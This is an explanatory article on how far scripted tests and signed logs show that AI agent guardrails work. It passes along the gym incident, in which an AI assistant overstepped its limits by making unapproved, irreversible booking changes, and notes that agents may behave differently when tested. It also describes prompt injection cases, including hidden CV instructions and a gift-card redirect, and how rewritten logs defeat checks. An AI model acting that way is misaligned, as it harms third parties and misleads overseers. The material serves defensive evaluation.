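# What scripted test demonstrations can and cannot establish about agent guardrails

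## Agents, guardrails and the claims made for them

An AI agent is a language model that uses tools to reach a goal set by a user, choosing for itself when to take steps such as running shell commands, opening web pages, querying a database or sending email. A guardrail is a component that allows, blocks or holds an agent's inputs, outputs or actions according to a policy. Sellers of agents and guardrails often back their products with a scripted demonstration, in which the seller chooses and runs a set of prepared attacks and all of them are blocked. They sometimes include a signed log of the run. How strongly the demonstration supports the seller's claim depends on how the agent is built and exactly what the claim is.

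### One tool call from start to finish

A language model on its own only produces text. The software around it, the harness, turns some of that text into action. *Harness Engineering* (2026), a study of the source code of eleven coding agents, defines an agent as a model plus a harness, where the harness is everything except the model: the loop that calls the model repeatedly, the tools, the context and the safety controls. *What makes a harness a harness* (2026) gives the example of Claude Code, which is a harness with Claude as the model inside it. Some official documents, such as NIST's *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026), call the harness "scaffolding software".

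Suppose a user asks an agent to summarise customer feedback held in a database. The harness assembles a prompt from its standing instructions, the user's request and a list of the available tools, and sends it to the model. The model replies with a tool call, a short structured text that names a tool (here, one that runs database queries) and gives its arguments (the query). The query has not yet run. Without a guardrail, the harness passes the query to the database, which runs it. The harness then adds the result to the next prompt, and the model either writes its summary or makes another call.

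*AEGIS* (Yuan, Su and Zhao, 2026) describes a guardrail that sits between the call and the database. It suspends the agent and sends the call to a separate service. The service extracts the text from the arguments, including deeply nested text, compares it with 22 patterns typical of attacks or data leaks, and checks the call against the operator's policies. It then returns one of three decisions. "Allow" lets the query run. "Block" stops it and sends the agent a refusal instead of data. "Pending" holds the call for a human reviewer, who has five minutes to decide while the agent waits. The service logs each decision. The guardrail should let through a query that reads the feedback table, but not one that also deletes a table of audit records.

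### Prompt injection

Prompt injection is an attack that puts instructions into text the model reads, so that the agent does something its user did not ask for. The attacker may type the instructions directly or, in indirect prompt injection, leave them in a web page, email or document that the agent later opens.

In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, gives the example of a recruiter who uses a language model to score CVs and a candidate who hides text in one telling the model to approve it. The trick can work because a language model predicts the next piece of text from everything in its prompt, and nothing inside the model enforces a boundary between instructions and data. David C concludes that developers may never fully remove the weakness, and he warns buyers about any product whose maker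 claims to "stop" it.

### Where a guardrail can sit

The simplest way to give an agent a rule is to write it in the prompt. For example, an operator's standing instructions can tell the agent never to issue a refund above a certain sum. *From Alignment to Access Control* (2026) calls such rules "Pretty Please" policies, because they guide the model without guaranteeing that it will comply, and an attacker's injected text can counteract them.

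A classifier, often a second and smaller model, reads the agent's inputs or outputs and flags what looks harmful. Its weakness is that it judges text. *AgentTrust* (2026) notes that its verdict on a command that wipes a disk will depend on the surrounding words, when the important fact is that the command can't be undone. OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) reports that classifiers of incoming text do not usually catch fully developed injection attacks, which now resemble social engineering. Detecting one is about as hard as detecting a lie, often without the necessary context.

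A tool-call check, such as the one in *AEGIS*, examines the proposed action and can also consult facts from outside the conversation. *LEANGUARD* (Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a shop's agent, while handling an exchange, follows an instruction injected into a tool's output and tries to bill the price difference to an attacker's gift card. The guardrail denies the call because the card is not on the customer's account and the customer has not confirmed the exchange. The agent then asks the customer, who confirms, and the corrected call goes through. Injected text claiming that the customer had already agreed would make no difference, because the guardrail accepts a confirmation only from a trusted record.

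Sandboxes and network boundaries are forms of containment, which means they keep an agent's effects inside a stated boundary, whatever prompted its actions. A sandbox might confine the agent's programs to one folder, and a network boundary might allow outgoing connections only to listed addresses. The Frontier Model Forum's *Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents* (2026) classes both as deterministic controls, unlike classifiers, which are probabilistic. It also notes that the same injection may do little in a tightly sandboxed agent but cause a data leak in one with broad access to files and stored credentials.

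A guardrail can check only the actions that pass through it, so its position matters. *guardscope* (Toyoda, Leung and U, 2026) lists 15 routes by which an agent's action can take effect. A gateway in front of the harness receives tool requests in full detail, but it never receives a network connection that the agent's code opens directly. A control in the operating system's kernel can observe nearly all the routes, but not the tool's name or the session's context. A guardrail can therefore pass every test sent through its gateway even if other actions in the system bypass it.

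### Three kinds of evidence

In a scripted demonstration, the party presenting the product chooses the test cases and expected outcomes, then runs the tests. *AEGIS* includes one such demonstration, in which the guardrail blocked all 48 attacks that its developers had selected. Such test suites are inexpensive, repeatable and good for detecting when a software update has broken something. Their attacks are usually static, meaning that they are written in advance and do not change in response to the guardrail.

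Red-teaming is testing in which people or programs try to make the system fail. Red-teamers can use adaptive attacks, revising each attempt based on how the defence responded to the last. *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes how OpenAI automates some of this testing, using reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward, to look for working attacks on its browser agent before criminals find them. A successful attack proves that a weakness exists, but a failed campaign is harder to interpret because the result depends on the attackers' skill, their access and the number of attempts they had.

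Formal verification replaces trials with a proof. Engineers write a mathematical description of the system and a specification, the exact property it should have, and a computer checks a proof that the description satisfies the specification in every case. *Containment Verification* (Moon and Varshney, 2026) applies this to the software around an AI model. The proof assumes that the model may return any action the software's interface can express, and shows that the software lets through only effects the policy permits. The result applies to the running product provided every outside effect passes through that interface.

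### Why "our agent is safe" cannot be tested

In August 2026 the Australian Signals Directorate (2026), the country's signals intelligence and cyber security agency, drew attention to a news report about an AI assistant that had made unapproved changes in a gym's booking system. The assistant reserved classes further ahead than the gym allowed and removed another customer from a waiting list, which it could not undo. The agency attributed the incident to the agent pursuing its user's request and did not mention an attacker. Whether the agent was "safe" depends on whose rules count. It completed the user's task but got past the gym's limits, and a guardrail that blocked every prompt injection might have had nothing to block.

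Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, use the sentence "our agent is safe" as an example of a claim that fails before anyone opens a record. Borrowing from the standards that professional auditors apply before accepting an engagement, they call a claim auditable when it specifies four elements:

- the policy, and which version of it;
- the actions and the period that the claim is about;
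- the records that would settle it, which the checker must be able to obtain, and who writes each of them;
- the decision rule that leads from the records to a verdict.

All four have to be in place before the check begins. Otherwise, whoever makes the claim can adjust its meaning to fit the records.

The rule then yields one of three verdicts. A claim that every action met the policy is *contradicted* when the records show one genuine violation within its scope. If the violation is an omission, such as a missing approval, the record that should contain it must be complete. The claim is *supported* when there is evidence that the records captured every action in scope, and each action conforms. In all other cases it is *undecidable*, and the auditor names the record that would have settled it. Such a claim is therefore far easier to contradict than to support. A lost log counts neither as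 a violation nor in the seller's favour.

A vendor might advertise a shop's agent with the claim "Our guardrail stops unauthorised refunds." An auditable version might read as follows.

| Element | Entry |
|---|---|
| Policy and version | Refund policy R, version 4: each refund goes to the payment method on the order, does not exceed the price paid, and follows the customer's confirmation |
| Actions and period | Every refund that the agent issued in this shop from 1 to 30 September 2026 |
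| Records and writers | Refund ledger (the payment company); orders (the shop's order system); confirmations (the shop's login service); tool calls (the harness) |
| Decision rule | Contradicted if the records establish one refund by the agent that breaks R; supported if they capture every refund by the agent in September and each one meets R; otherwise undecidable |

The new version is much narrower. It does not cover discounts or October, and "unauthorised" now has a fixed meaning. It also names records that the harness does not write. These matter because Zhao and colleagues prove, under stated assumptions, that the audited party's own records can never be enough for a verdict of "supported".

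The rewritten claim also leaves out the guardrail's role. The sales sentence credited the guardrail with stopping refunds, but the rewritten claim concerns only which refunds took place, so a month without any attacks would support it just as well. A claim about the guardrail's own strength needs tests. A scripted demonstration can supply some, but it is direct evidence only about the test cases on the day they were run. Applying the results to the September refunds takes further argument.

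### Existence, rate and universal claims

Claims about guardrails also differ in how much they assert. "It blocked this attack" is an existence claim, and one well-documented case is enough to establish it. But the attack may have failed for another reason. According to OpenAI, most of the attacks it knows of against ChatGPT fail because the safety-trained model refuses to go along with them. A harmless outcome therefore doesn't prove that a separate guardrail did anything. Similarly, a "blocked" log entry records the guardrail's decision but doesn't prove that the action never took place. Toyoda and colleagues accept a denial only when a separate sensor in the operating system confirms that the action left no trace.

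"It blocks 99% of attacks of this kind" is a rate claim. It needs a defined population of attacks, a number of attempts, a criterion of success and a description of the system under test, and the rate can change a lot when any of these changes. VentureBeat reported an example from Anthropic's results for Claude Opus 4.6, a model from February 2026. In a restricted coding environment, none of 200 prompt injection attempts succeeded. When the model operated a graphical interface with extended reasoning, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time without safeguards. By the 200th attempt, the breach rate had reached 78.6% without safeguards and 57.1% with them.

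Newer models do better, but the same caution applies to them. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser based prompt injection* cites Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Opus 5 (July 2026). It gives an attack success rate of zero across 129 browser scenarios, and of 2.0% after 15 attempts on a more general test by the security firm Gray Swan. The zero rate is impressive, but it applies only to those scenarios and the attackers who worked on them.

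A universal claim has the form "no such action can occur". One counterexample refutes it, and passed tests can establish it only if they cover every possible case. Moon and Varshney accordingly rank guarantees by the situations they cover. Red-teaming is at the empirical level, which covers only the inputs tested. Guarantees for a stated distribution of inputs rank higher, and universal guarantees rank highest. In their scheme, only a proof about the containing software can reach the universal level.

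*LEANGUARD* makes both a universal claim and a rate claim. Its proof implies that the agent cannot cause any change that the written policy forbids, provided the guardrail's information is accurate and every consequential call passes through it. On a red-teaming benchmark, Sankar and colleagues found that the guardrail cut the share of successful direct prompt injections from 57.9% to 5.9%. The two results are compatible. If the proof's conditions held during the test, the remaining attacks succeeded without any forbidden call, which can happen when the benchmark counts as harm something that the policy allows. The same configuration, which let the agent read data but change nothing, also cut its success on harmless tasks from 53.1% to 12.5%. A seller who quoted only the attack figures would be accurate but would omit most of what a shop needs to know.

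### Four questions about any demonstration

When a seller presents a series of blocked attacks and a log, this evidence raises four separate questions, and a good answer to one does not help answer the others.

1. *Is the record unaltered?* This is a question of integrity. Signatures and similar techniques can make a log tamper-evident, so that a checker can detect later changes.
2. *Is the record complete?* If a seller ran sixty attacks and logged the forty-eight that failed, the signature on that log would verify perfectly.
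3. *Do the tests cover the claim?* Forty-eight database attacks have little bearing on an agent whose main exposure is to email from strangers, however honest the log.
4. *Does the result hold in deployment?* The buyer's system may differ from the one on show, and it will go on changing. *Don't Blame the Large Language Model* (2026) observes that an update to the harness can fundamentally alter an agent's behaviour while the model stays the same. The agent may also behave differently because it is under test, a possibility that the Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), written jointly with agencies in four other countries, lists among the risks of agents.

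## What a passed scripted test shows

In March 2026, Yuan and colleagues reported that AEGIS blocked all 48 attacks in their test. They describe their paper as a demonstration paper, a short format for presenting working software. They also report the number of attacks of each kind, the false positives and the known limits, so readers can judge how much they can conclude from the score.

### The AEGIS suite

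A small library inside the agent's software intercepts each tool call and sends it to the gateway, the separate service described earlier, which extracts the text, scans it and applies the operator's policies. The gateway can extract up to 10,000 pieces of text from up to 32 levels of nesting, and it treats a call that exceeds either limit as suspicious. It scans the text using 22 detection patterns in seven categories. It gives more weight to the content of the arguments than to the name of the tool, so relabelling a dangerous call does little to disguise it. The gateway blocks calls that break a policy, such as read-only access to a database, and holds other high-risk calls for review.

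The gateway also signs its records and chains them together so that tampering can be detected. The attacks are based on earlier research benchmarks and on techniques documented by OWASP, a non-profit that publishes lists of common software security risks.

| Category | What the attack attempts | Detection patterns | Attacks, all blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| SQL injection | Adding hostile commands to a database query | 7 | 11 |
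| Prompt injection | Overriding the model's instructions | 3 | 11 |
| Shell injection | Adding hostile commands to a shell call | 4 | 8 |
| Path traversal | Reaching files outside the permitted folder | 4 | 7 |
| Sensitive files | Reading passwords, keys and similar files | 2 | 6 |
| Depth evasion | Hiding text deep inside nested arguments | None (extraction handles it) | 3 |
| Data exfiltration | Sending a large amount of data to an outside address | 1 | 2 |
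| Personal data | Leaking details such as card numbers | 1 | 0 |
| Total | | 22 | 48 |

The suite contains no attacks on personal data, although an appendix shows AEGIS holding one such call for review. The prompt injection category is narrower than its name suggests, because its patterns only match telltale phrases in the agent's outgoing calls. A successful injection can instead lead to a call with no unusual wording, such as a normal-looking payment to the wrong account, which only an operator's policy could stop.

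AEGIS also wrongly flagged six of 500 harmless test calls, or 1.2%. It added a median delay of 8.3 milliseconds across 1,000 calls. The software passed all 116 of its unit tests, which are automatic checks on individual parts of a program.

The live demonstration has three scenarios. In the first, audience members send ordinary queries to an agent powered by Claude and watch its tool calls appear on a dashboard. In the second, they try SQL injection, path traversal and prompt injection, which the gateway blocks. In the third, AEGIS holds a high-risk call until an audience member decides whether to allow it. The attack scenario is less scripted than the suite because the audience supplies the inputs, but it covers only kinds of attack that AEGIS has patterns for.

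Yuan and colleagues write that their test suite covers known kinds of attack and is not exhaustive, that fixed patterns may miss new variants, and that larger and more varied tests remain to be done. They also exclude attacks that bypass the library, such as code calling a tool directly from outside the instrumented client. On a project page, they present AEGIS as a complement to safety work on the model itself. They conclude that checking calls before they run can be practical, fast and ready to deploy, which is a much more modest claim than saying that an agent using AEGIS is safe.

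### What a clean run establishes

A clean run shows that the guardrail is working software and that it blocks these 48 inputs. The live case study also shows that the guardrail is connected to an agent. Claude proposed a destructive database call, the gateway blocked it within 6.2 milliseconds, and the agent explained the refusal to the user. This is useful evidence for a buyer whose agent currently has no check between the model and the database. However, it proves the connection only for the setup shown. AEGIS supports 14 agent frameworks (ready-made software for building agents), and a live run with one of them does not test the other 13.

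The suite is also useful for checking later updates. AEGIS relies on fixed patterns, so the same input should produce the same decision unless the software or its settings have changed.

A rerun can only catch faults that its cases exercise. *AgentTrust* describes another guardrail that checks tool calls against rules, and reports the effect of switching off the component that decodes disguised shell commands. On the developer's own suite of 300 cases, accuracy stayed at 95.0%. On a broader set of 630 cases, the share of dangerous actions that got through rose from 6.4% to 15.7%. The smaller suite contained few disguised commands, so rerunning it would not have revealed that the component had stopped working. Switching off a different component, which looks for attacks spread over several steps, changed neither result, because both suites test each action in isolation.

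Fixed cases also make it easy to compare designs. *Attestation is All You Need* (2026) describes a different system, also called AEGIS, built for agents on high-performance computers. Its developers ran it and four alternatives on the same attack traces. This AEGIS detected all four classes of attack, while three of the alternatives detected two each and the fourth detected none. The result shows the design can catch attacks the others miss, but four cases are far too few to estimate how often it would miss other attacks.

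### Replays and live runs

In a replay, testers feed prepared tool calls to a guardrail and record its decisions, without a language model taking part. In a live run, a model reads the user's request and any hostile text, then chooses its own calls. In *From Attack Surface to Defense Architecture*, Hegelich, Sarhan and colleagues (2026) used a replay for safety reasons, giving their guardrail 132 attack calls without letting destructive commands run. The 48 attacks on AEGIS also appear to be prepared calls, since Yuan and colleagues mention a live model only in their case study and demonstration.

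According to *SafeMCP* (2026), a replay is enough to test a guardrail that stops the agent, because a recorded run and a live run would end at the same point. If the guardrail instead makes the agent choose again or changes which tools it can use, testers need a live agent, because the rest of the run may differ from the recording.

The run may not end when AEGIS refuses a call, and the agent might try to reach the same result another way. A replay can show that the gateway refuses a particular call, but not that the agent does no harm afterwards. *MobileGrail* (2026) first measures a phone-agent guardrail's decisions on recorded steps, then compares a live agent's runs with and without the guardrail on 110 tasks.

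Repeating a test is also more informative in a live run. If AEGIS's developers replayed their 48 calls a thousand times, they would still have only 48 results, because fixed patterns give the same answers each time. A model's behaviour varies even when the input is identical. *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, from the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), describes tests of an agent running on a 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Across five malicious tasks, the average attack success rate rose from 57% with one attempt per attack to 80% with 25 attempts.

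A live demonstration that goes well once is therefore weak evidence that it would go well every time, and Yuan and colleagues do not report repeating theirs. The CAISI result also shows that repeating one attack cannot replace testing different ones. If every attempt had the same independent 57% chance of success, nearly all the attacks would have worked within 25 attempts. The average was only 80%, so the agent resisted some attacks much better than others.

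### From "all blocked" to "attacks are blocked"

Moving from "AEGIS blocked all 48 attacks" to "AEGIS blocks attacks of these kinds" requires five further premises:

1. The 48 cases are a random sample of the attacks that the guardrail will face.
2. The cases are independent, so that each gives the guardrail a separate chance to fail.
3. Nobody chose the cases with the detection rules in view, or wrote the rules to fit the cases.
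4. Each attack would have succeeded without the guardrail.
5. Harmless work still gets through.

If the test cases are independent and randomly sampled, we can use the score to calculate an upper limit on the guardrail's miss rate, the share of attacks it fails to block. Even with these generous assumptions, the limit is higher than most people would expect.

### The zero-failure bound

Suppose that a guardrail misses a share *p* of attacks. The chance that it blocks *n* random, independent attacks in a row is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The higher the miss rate, the less likely a clean run becomes. The zero-failure bound is the miss rate at which the chance of a clean run is exactly 5%:

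*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

If a guardrail blocks all 48 attacks in a test, the upper bound on its miss rate is 6.05% at 95% confidence. A guardrail with a higher miss rate would have had less than a 5% chance of blocking them all. The guardrail could still miss roughly one attack in 17.

| Clean trials | Upper bound on the miss rate |
|---|---|
| 2 (AEGIS, data exfiltration) | 78% |
| 3 (AEGIS, depth evasion) | 63% |
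| 11 (AEGIS, SQL injection) | 24% |
| 48 (AEGIS, whole suite) | 6.05% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 2,995 | 0.1% |

For more than about 30 trials, the bound is close to 3/*n*, so making it ten times smaller takes about ten times as many clean trials. To claim that at most one attack in a thousand gets through, a seller would need about 2,995 clean trials.

The bound for the whole suite can hide how little evidence there is about a particular danger. A hospital might care most about patient records leaving its network. Only the two data exfiltration attacks test that directly, and their results are compatible with a miss rate of 78%. CAISI recommends examining each task's results for a similar reason. Its five malicious tasks ranged from sending a harmless email to stealing files and demanding a ransom, and the average success rate hid large differences between them.

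Even a low miss rate can be a problem if the attacker can keep trying. If the rate were 6.05%, an attacker who made 25 independent attempts would have a 79% chance of getting at least one through.

### Cases that share a template

Test cases are rarely independent, because people who write them tend to produce several variants of one idea. A guardrail that detects one variant will probably detect the others. AEGIS's depth-evasion attacks, for example, bury hostile text at 9, 20 and 50 levels of nesting. The cases at 9 and 20 levels test the same function in almost the same way. The case at 50 levels exceeds the limit of 32, so the gateway flags the call without having to detect the hostile text.

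Survey statisticians have a standard correction for samples made up of similar groups. It gives the effective sample size, the number of independent cases that would be equally informative:

effective sample size = *n* / (1 + (*m* − 1)*r*)

Here *m* is the number of cases in each group, and *r* measures how similar the results within a group are, from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (always the same).

If we treat the 48 attacks as seven groups of about seven cases and assume that *r* is 0.5, the effective sample size is 48 / (1 + 6 × 0.5) = 12, and the zero-failure bound rises from 6.05% to about 22%. If *r* were 1, the suite would count as about seven cases and the bound would be about 35%.

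Nobody can calculate *r* from a clean run, because when every case passes there is no variation to measure. Anyone who uses the formula has to justify a value for *r* by examining how similar the cases are, which buyers can't do if the vendor publishes only the total.

### Cases chosen by hand

The effective sample size corrects for similarity between cases, but not for how testers chose them. To draw a random sample of attacks, a tester would need a list of the attacks the guardrail could face and some idea of how common each one is. Yuan and colleagues instead selected examples of published techniques. That is a sensible way to prepare a demonstration, but it means the 6.05% does not apply to any defined population of attacks.

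When people choose the cases, the score depends on their choices as well as on the guardrail. A weak guardrail tested on 48 easy cases can score higher than a strong one tested on hard cases. The true miss rate for the attacks a customer will face could therefore be far above or far below 6.05%, and the formula can't be used to determine which. Adding more hand-picked cases lowers the calculated bound without solving this problem. Passing three thousand easy cases would give a bound of 0.1% and still show only that the guardrail handles easy cases.

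Even a perfectly random sample would not show how well a guardrail stops attackers, because attackers don't choose at random. Suppose 2% of the variants of some attack get past a guardrail. The guardrail would then block every variant in a random sample of 48 about 38% of the time. An attacker who finds a variant that works can keep using it, and for that attacker the guardrail's miss rate is close to 100%.

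### Rules written alongside the tests

When the same team writes the attacks and the detection rules, the two are likely to match. In AEGIS, six of the seven attack categories have a detection category of the same name. The seventh, depth evasion, uses nesting depths on both sides of the gateway's limit. Testing just inside and outside a limit is good engineering because it checks that the software does what its developers intended, but it does not show how the software handles attacks they didn't think of. Yuan and colleagues do not report holding back a set of attacks until they had finished the detection patterns.

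Hegelich and colleagues published their results from before and after such fitting. On the first run, their guardrail blocked 124 of 132 attacks, or 93.9%. The team found that three of the eight misses would have had no effect, because their system runs programs without a shell to carry out the hidden commands. The other five exposed real gaps. After the team added five rules, the guardrail blocked all 132 attacks in a rerun of the same suite.

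The 95% confidence interval for the block rate was 88.4% to 97.4% before the repairs and 97.2% to 100% afterwards. The new interval probably doesn't apply to unfamiliar attacks, because the suite was no longer an independent test once the team had used it to write rules. If it did apply, five narrow rules would have removed most of the guardrail's weaknesses. Hegelich and colleagues reasonably call the perfect score "conformance", since it is evidence that the repairs work. The original 93.9% is a better guide to how the guardrail would do against new attacks.

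An early version of *AgentTrust* with 22 rules gave the right verdict on 44.3% of the 300 cases now in its suite. The next version added 46 rules and reached 94.0%. Some of that gain may carry over to other attacks, but the score alone can't show how much. The developer also wrote four optional rules that match invented web addresses in the test cases. Loading them raises the score from 95.0% to 97.0%, although no customer would ever meet those addresses. The developer leaves these rules out of the headline figure and keeps them separate from the rules customers use.

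To reduce the overlap, the developer wrote the 630 additional cases after freezing a version of the rules. But when one of these cases exposed a gap, the developer added a rule and kept the case in the suite. The reported accuracy of 96.7% therefore includes cases that had already led to repairs, and the developer does not present it as accuracy on unseen attacks. Both teams were open about these changes. If a seller published only the final score, buyers could not tell whether a guardrail had passed on its first attempt or only after many repairs.

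Simple pattern lists can do badly on test suites they were not designed to pass. In *AgentTrust*, a list of 50 common patterns missed 88.4% of the actions it should have blocked. In the study by Hegelich and colleagues, a different list missed 56.1% of the attacks. In both studies, the developers of a competing guardrail wrote the list as a baseline, so a well-maintained commercial list might do better. Still, these results suggest that a pattern-based guardrail's perfect score may not carry over to someone else's tests.

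### The run without a guardrail

Blocking an attack prevents harm only if the attack would otherwise have worked. Testers can check this by running the same attack with the guardrail switched off, as a control. Yuan and colleagues do not report a control for their 48 attacks.

This matters more for some kinds of attack than for others. If a destructive command reaches a database and the agent's account has permission to run it, the command will probably work. Prompt injection is less certain to work, because the model may ignore the hostile text. *AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that a standard attack succeeded only 0.3% of the time against an agent using Claude Haiku 4.5 with no defence, so a guardrail that did nothing would have appeared to stop nearly every attack.

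A control also has to measure the right outcome. The study by Hegelich and colleagues includes a configuration without a guardrail, which blocked none of the 132 attacks because it approves every call by definition. The commands did not run, so the result does not show how many attacks would have caused harm. A more informative control would run the attacks in a disposable environment and check what changed.

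The system in *Where Agent Defenses Fail* (2026) has an observer that records the effects of the agent's actions independently of both the guardrail and the sandbox. The paper also points out that an agent's later steps can differ between configurations. If an attack works in one run without the guardrail and fails in one run with it, chance could explain the difference. Testers can address this by repeating both runs and comparing the success rates.

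A control can even show that a guardrail makes attacks more likely to succeed. *When the Manual Lies* (2026) reports an experiment with attacks hidden in the descriptions of an agent's tools. Filters based on LlamaGuard, a safety classifier from Meta, reduced attack success by only 15.3% on GPT-4o and increased it on Gemini 2.5 Pro. A count of blocked attacks would have missed that increase. The authors suggest that the filter's instructions may have interfered with Gemini's own tendency to refuse. Both models are now old.

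Even a very small demonstration can include a control. In Assay's *Tamper-evident evidence for AI agent runs*, a program checks the record of an agent's run, changes one character and checks it again. Viewers see the check pass and then fail, so they know it doesn't approve everything. The program also lists the limits of a pass. For example, a pass does not prove that the record contains every action. A guardrail vendor could similarly show an attack succeeding with the guardrail off and failing with it on, then show that the guardrail still allows a harmless task.

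### Whether harmless work gets through

A guardrail that blocked every call would also score 48 out of 48. When Hegelich and colleagues used a small language model as a judge, it blocked all 132 attacks but also 118 of 120 harmless calls. *AgentTrust* reports a similar result for NeMo Guardrails, an NVIDIA product designed mainly for chatbots. It missed none of the dangerous actions in the suite of 300 but flagged 96.2% of the safe ones. Hegelich and colleagues expect a larger model to be a much better judge, so these results are not typical. They still show that a perfect block rate means little without a false-positive rate from the same configuration.

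AEGIS's false-positive rate of 1.2% is much better. If the 500 harmless calls were a random sample of a customer's work, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 0.4% to 2.6%. But AEGIS sampled them from what it calls "production-like workflows", which may differ from a customer's work.

In all six errors, one of the SQL injection patterns flagged a legitimate database query because its conditions contained an "or", as in a request for customers in France or Spain. An agent that only reads files might never trigger this error, while one that prepares sales reports might trigger it many times a day.

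Yuan and colleagues suggest making an exception for the tool concerned. That would reduce the false positives, but it could let through some attacks the pattern is meant to catch. A seller who made this change would need to rerun both the attacks and the harmless calls with the new settings. Otherwise, the seller might advertise a block rate from the strict version and a false-positive rate from the relaxed one, when no single version had achieved both.

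The false-positive rate per call can also understate the inconvenience to users, who care about whole tasks. *MobileGrail* counts a harmless run as a false positive if the guardrail blocks it even once. If AEGIS's errors occurred at random, a rate of 1.2% per call would interrupt about 21% of 20-call tasks. In practice, the interruptions would probably cluster in tasks with many database queries.

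### The value of blocking known attacks

A defender of scripted suites could reply that most real attacks are familiar, so a guardrail that stops them is worth having even if nobody knows how it would handle a new one.

A short list of patterns could catch many of the prompt injections found online, with a delay that few users would notice. Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang (2026), in *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, searched 1.2 billion web addresses and two databases of internet-connected systems, and confirmed about 15,300 prompt injections, 95% of which came from 54 templates. SecurityWeek reported that Google's own scan of public websites found pranks, attempts to deter AI agents, efforts to influence search results and some malicious attacks. According to OODA Loop's *Malicious AI Prompt Injection Attacks Increasing, but Sophistication Still Low*, the malicious attacks had become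 more common but were still fairly simple.

However, both scans started from known patterns. Khodayari and colleagues searched for 3,963 phrases associated with prompt injection, so they would have missed any attack that used none of them. Their results show that familiar attacks are common on the web, but not what share of all attacks they make up.

Most of the injections found were also ineffective. Across 5,200 trials, 13 models followed the injected instructions at most 8% of the time. The highest rate came from smaller models reading plain text. When models received the page with its structure intact, the rate was between 0.2% and 1.1%. A guardrail that blocked all of these injections would mostly be blocking attacks that would have failed anyway.

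The number of attacks is also a poor measure of the damage they could do. The most common template is only a request for meaningless output. For a company whose agent can make payments, one carefully designed attack could matter more than thousands of these requests, and is less likely to resemble a published example.

Matching known phrases also produces many false alarms. In the main web archive that Khodayari and colleagues searched, only 12,075 of 27,860 matches (43%) were real injections. The false positives included tutorials, documentation and news articles about prompt injection. Many of Google's early matches were also false positives, from research papers, educational posts and security articles. An agent helping a security team could trigger such a filter constantly.

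Blocking known attacks is still useful if the seller describes it that way and keeps the list up to date. Gavish (2026), writing for Google's security team in *Google Workspace’s continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections*, says that developers can't solve prompt injection once and move on. A suite of known attacks therefore needs a date and regular additions. The first run of each added attack best tests how the guardrail handles new attacks, because nobody has yet written a rule to stop that attack.

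## What a tamper-evident record adds

A first-run result helps a buyer only if the record of it is reliable. A seller could delete a failed run, repair the guardrail and present the second run as the first. AEGIS signs and chains its records, and several other products for agents do much the same. How much protection this gives depends on who wrote the record and who could have changed it.

### A hash chain over three entries

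A hash function turns a text of any length into a short value called a hash. With a good function such as SHA-256, changing one character of the text produces a completely different hash, and nobody knows a practical way to find two texts with the same hash.

In a hash chain, the software calculates each entry's hash from the entry itself and the hash of the entry before it. *aiAuthZ* (2026), which describes a system for authorising agents' tool calls, uses a typical formula:

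*hₙ* = SHA-256(*hₙ₋₁*, *n*, content of entry *n*)

A toy function makes it possible to follow the process by hand. Multiply the previous hash by 7, add a number that stands for the entry, and keep the last two digits. Suppose a seller tests three attacks, and the guardrail blocks the first, allows the second and blocks the third. Write each entry as the test number followed by 1 for "blocked" or 0 for "allowed", which gives 11, 20 and 31. Starting from zero:

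- Entry 1: 7 × 0 + 11 = 11, so the hash is 11.
- Entry 2: 7 × 11 + 20 = 97, so the hash is 97.
- Entry 3: 7 × 97 + 31 = 710, so the hash is 10.

The seller now changes entry 2 to "blocked", or 21. Anyone who repeats the calculation gets 7 × 11 + 21 = 98, but the log still contains 97, so the check fails. If the seller replaces the 97 with 98, the check fails at entry 3 instead, where the calculation now gives 717 and a hash of 17. But the seller can replace that hash too, and then the check passes.

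| Entry | Original log | Entry 2 altered | Whole chain recomputed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Blocked, hash 11 | Blocked, hash 11 | Blocked, hash 11 |
| 2 | Allowed, hash 97 | Blocked, hash 97 | Blocked, hash 98 |
| 3 | Blocked, hash 10 | Blocked, hash 10 | Blocked, hash 17 |
| Check | Passes | Fails at entry 2 | Passes |

A stronger hash function would not help, because the seller can rerun it to rebuild the chain without breaking it. *Agent Flight Recorder* (Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner, 2026) reports that recording and chaining one event took about 48 microseconds. At that speed, rebuilding a chain of 10,000 entries would take about half a second.

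Removing the end of a log is even easier. If the seller deletes entry 3, the first two entries still form a valid chain, which looks just like the log of a run with two tests. *BioFirewall* (2026) describes a biosecurity screen for agents that design genomes and acknowledges both weaknesses in the screen's log. The log's chain detects accidental damage and tampering by people without special access, but not a rewrite by someone who controls both the log and the program that verifies it.

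### Signatures, checkpoints and Merkle trees

A digital signature protects the chain against people who don't have the signing key. The seller signs the latest hash with a private key, and anyone can check the signature with the matching public key. Because the latest hash depends on every earlier entry, one signature covers the whole log. An intruder who edits the log can recompute the hashes but can't sign the new one. The seller has the key, so the signature doesn't prevent the seller from editing the log and signing it again.

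Schneier and Kelsey's *Cryptographic Support for Secure Logs on Untrusted Machines* describes a log whose earlier entries stay protected even if an attacker takes over the machine and its current key. After each entry, the machine replaces its secret key with a hash of that key and destroys the old one. An attacker who takes over at noon gets the noon key but can't work backwards to the morning's keys, so any change to the morning's entries can be detected. A trusted computer elsewhere knows the first key and can use it to check the log. Schneier and Kelsey point out that no such method can protect entries written after the takeover, because the attacker then controls what the machine writes. In a scripted demonstration, the seller controls the machine from the first entry, so the method has no earlier entries to protect.

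A checkpoint does restrict the seller. It is a copy of the latest hash, ideally with the number of entries, kept by someone other than the seller. If the buyer in the example had received "three entries, final hash 10" straight after the run, neither the rewritten log ending in 17 nor the shortened log would match. A customer, a timestamping service or a public log could hold the checkpoint. *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026) notes that an append-only log run by the same organisation still requires an auditor to trust that organisation.

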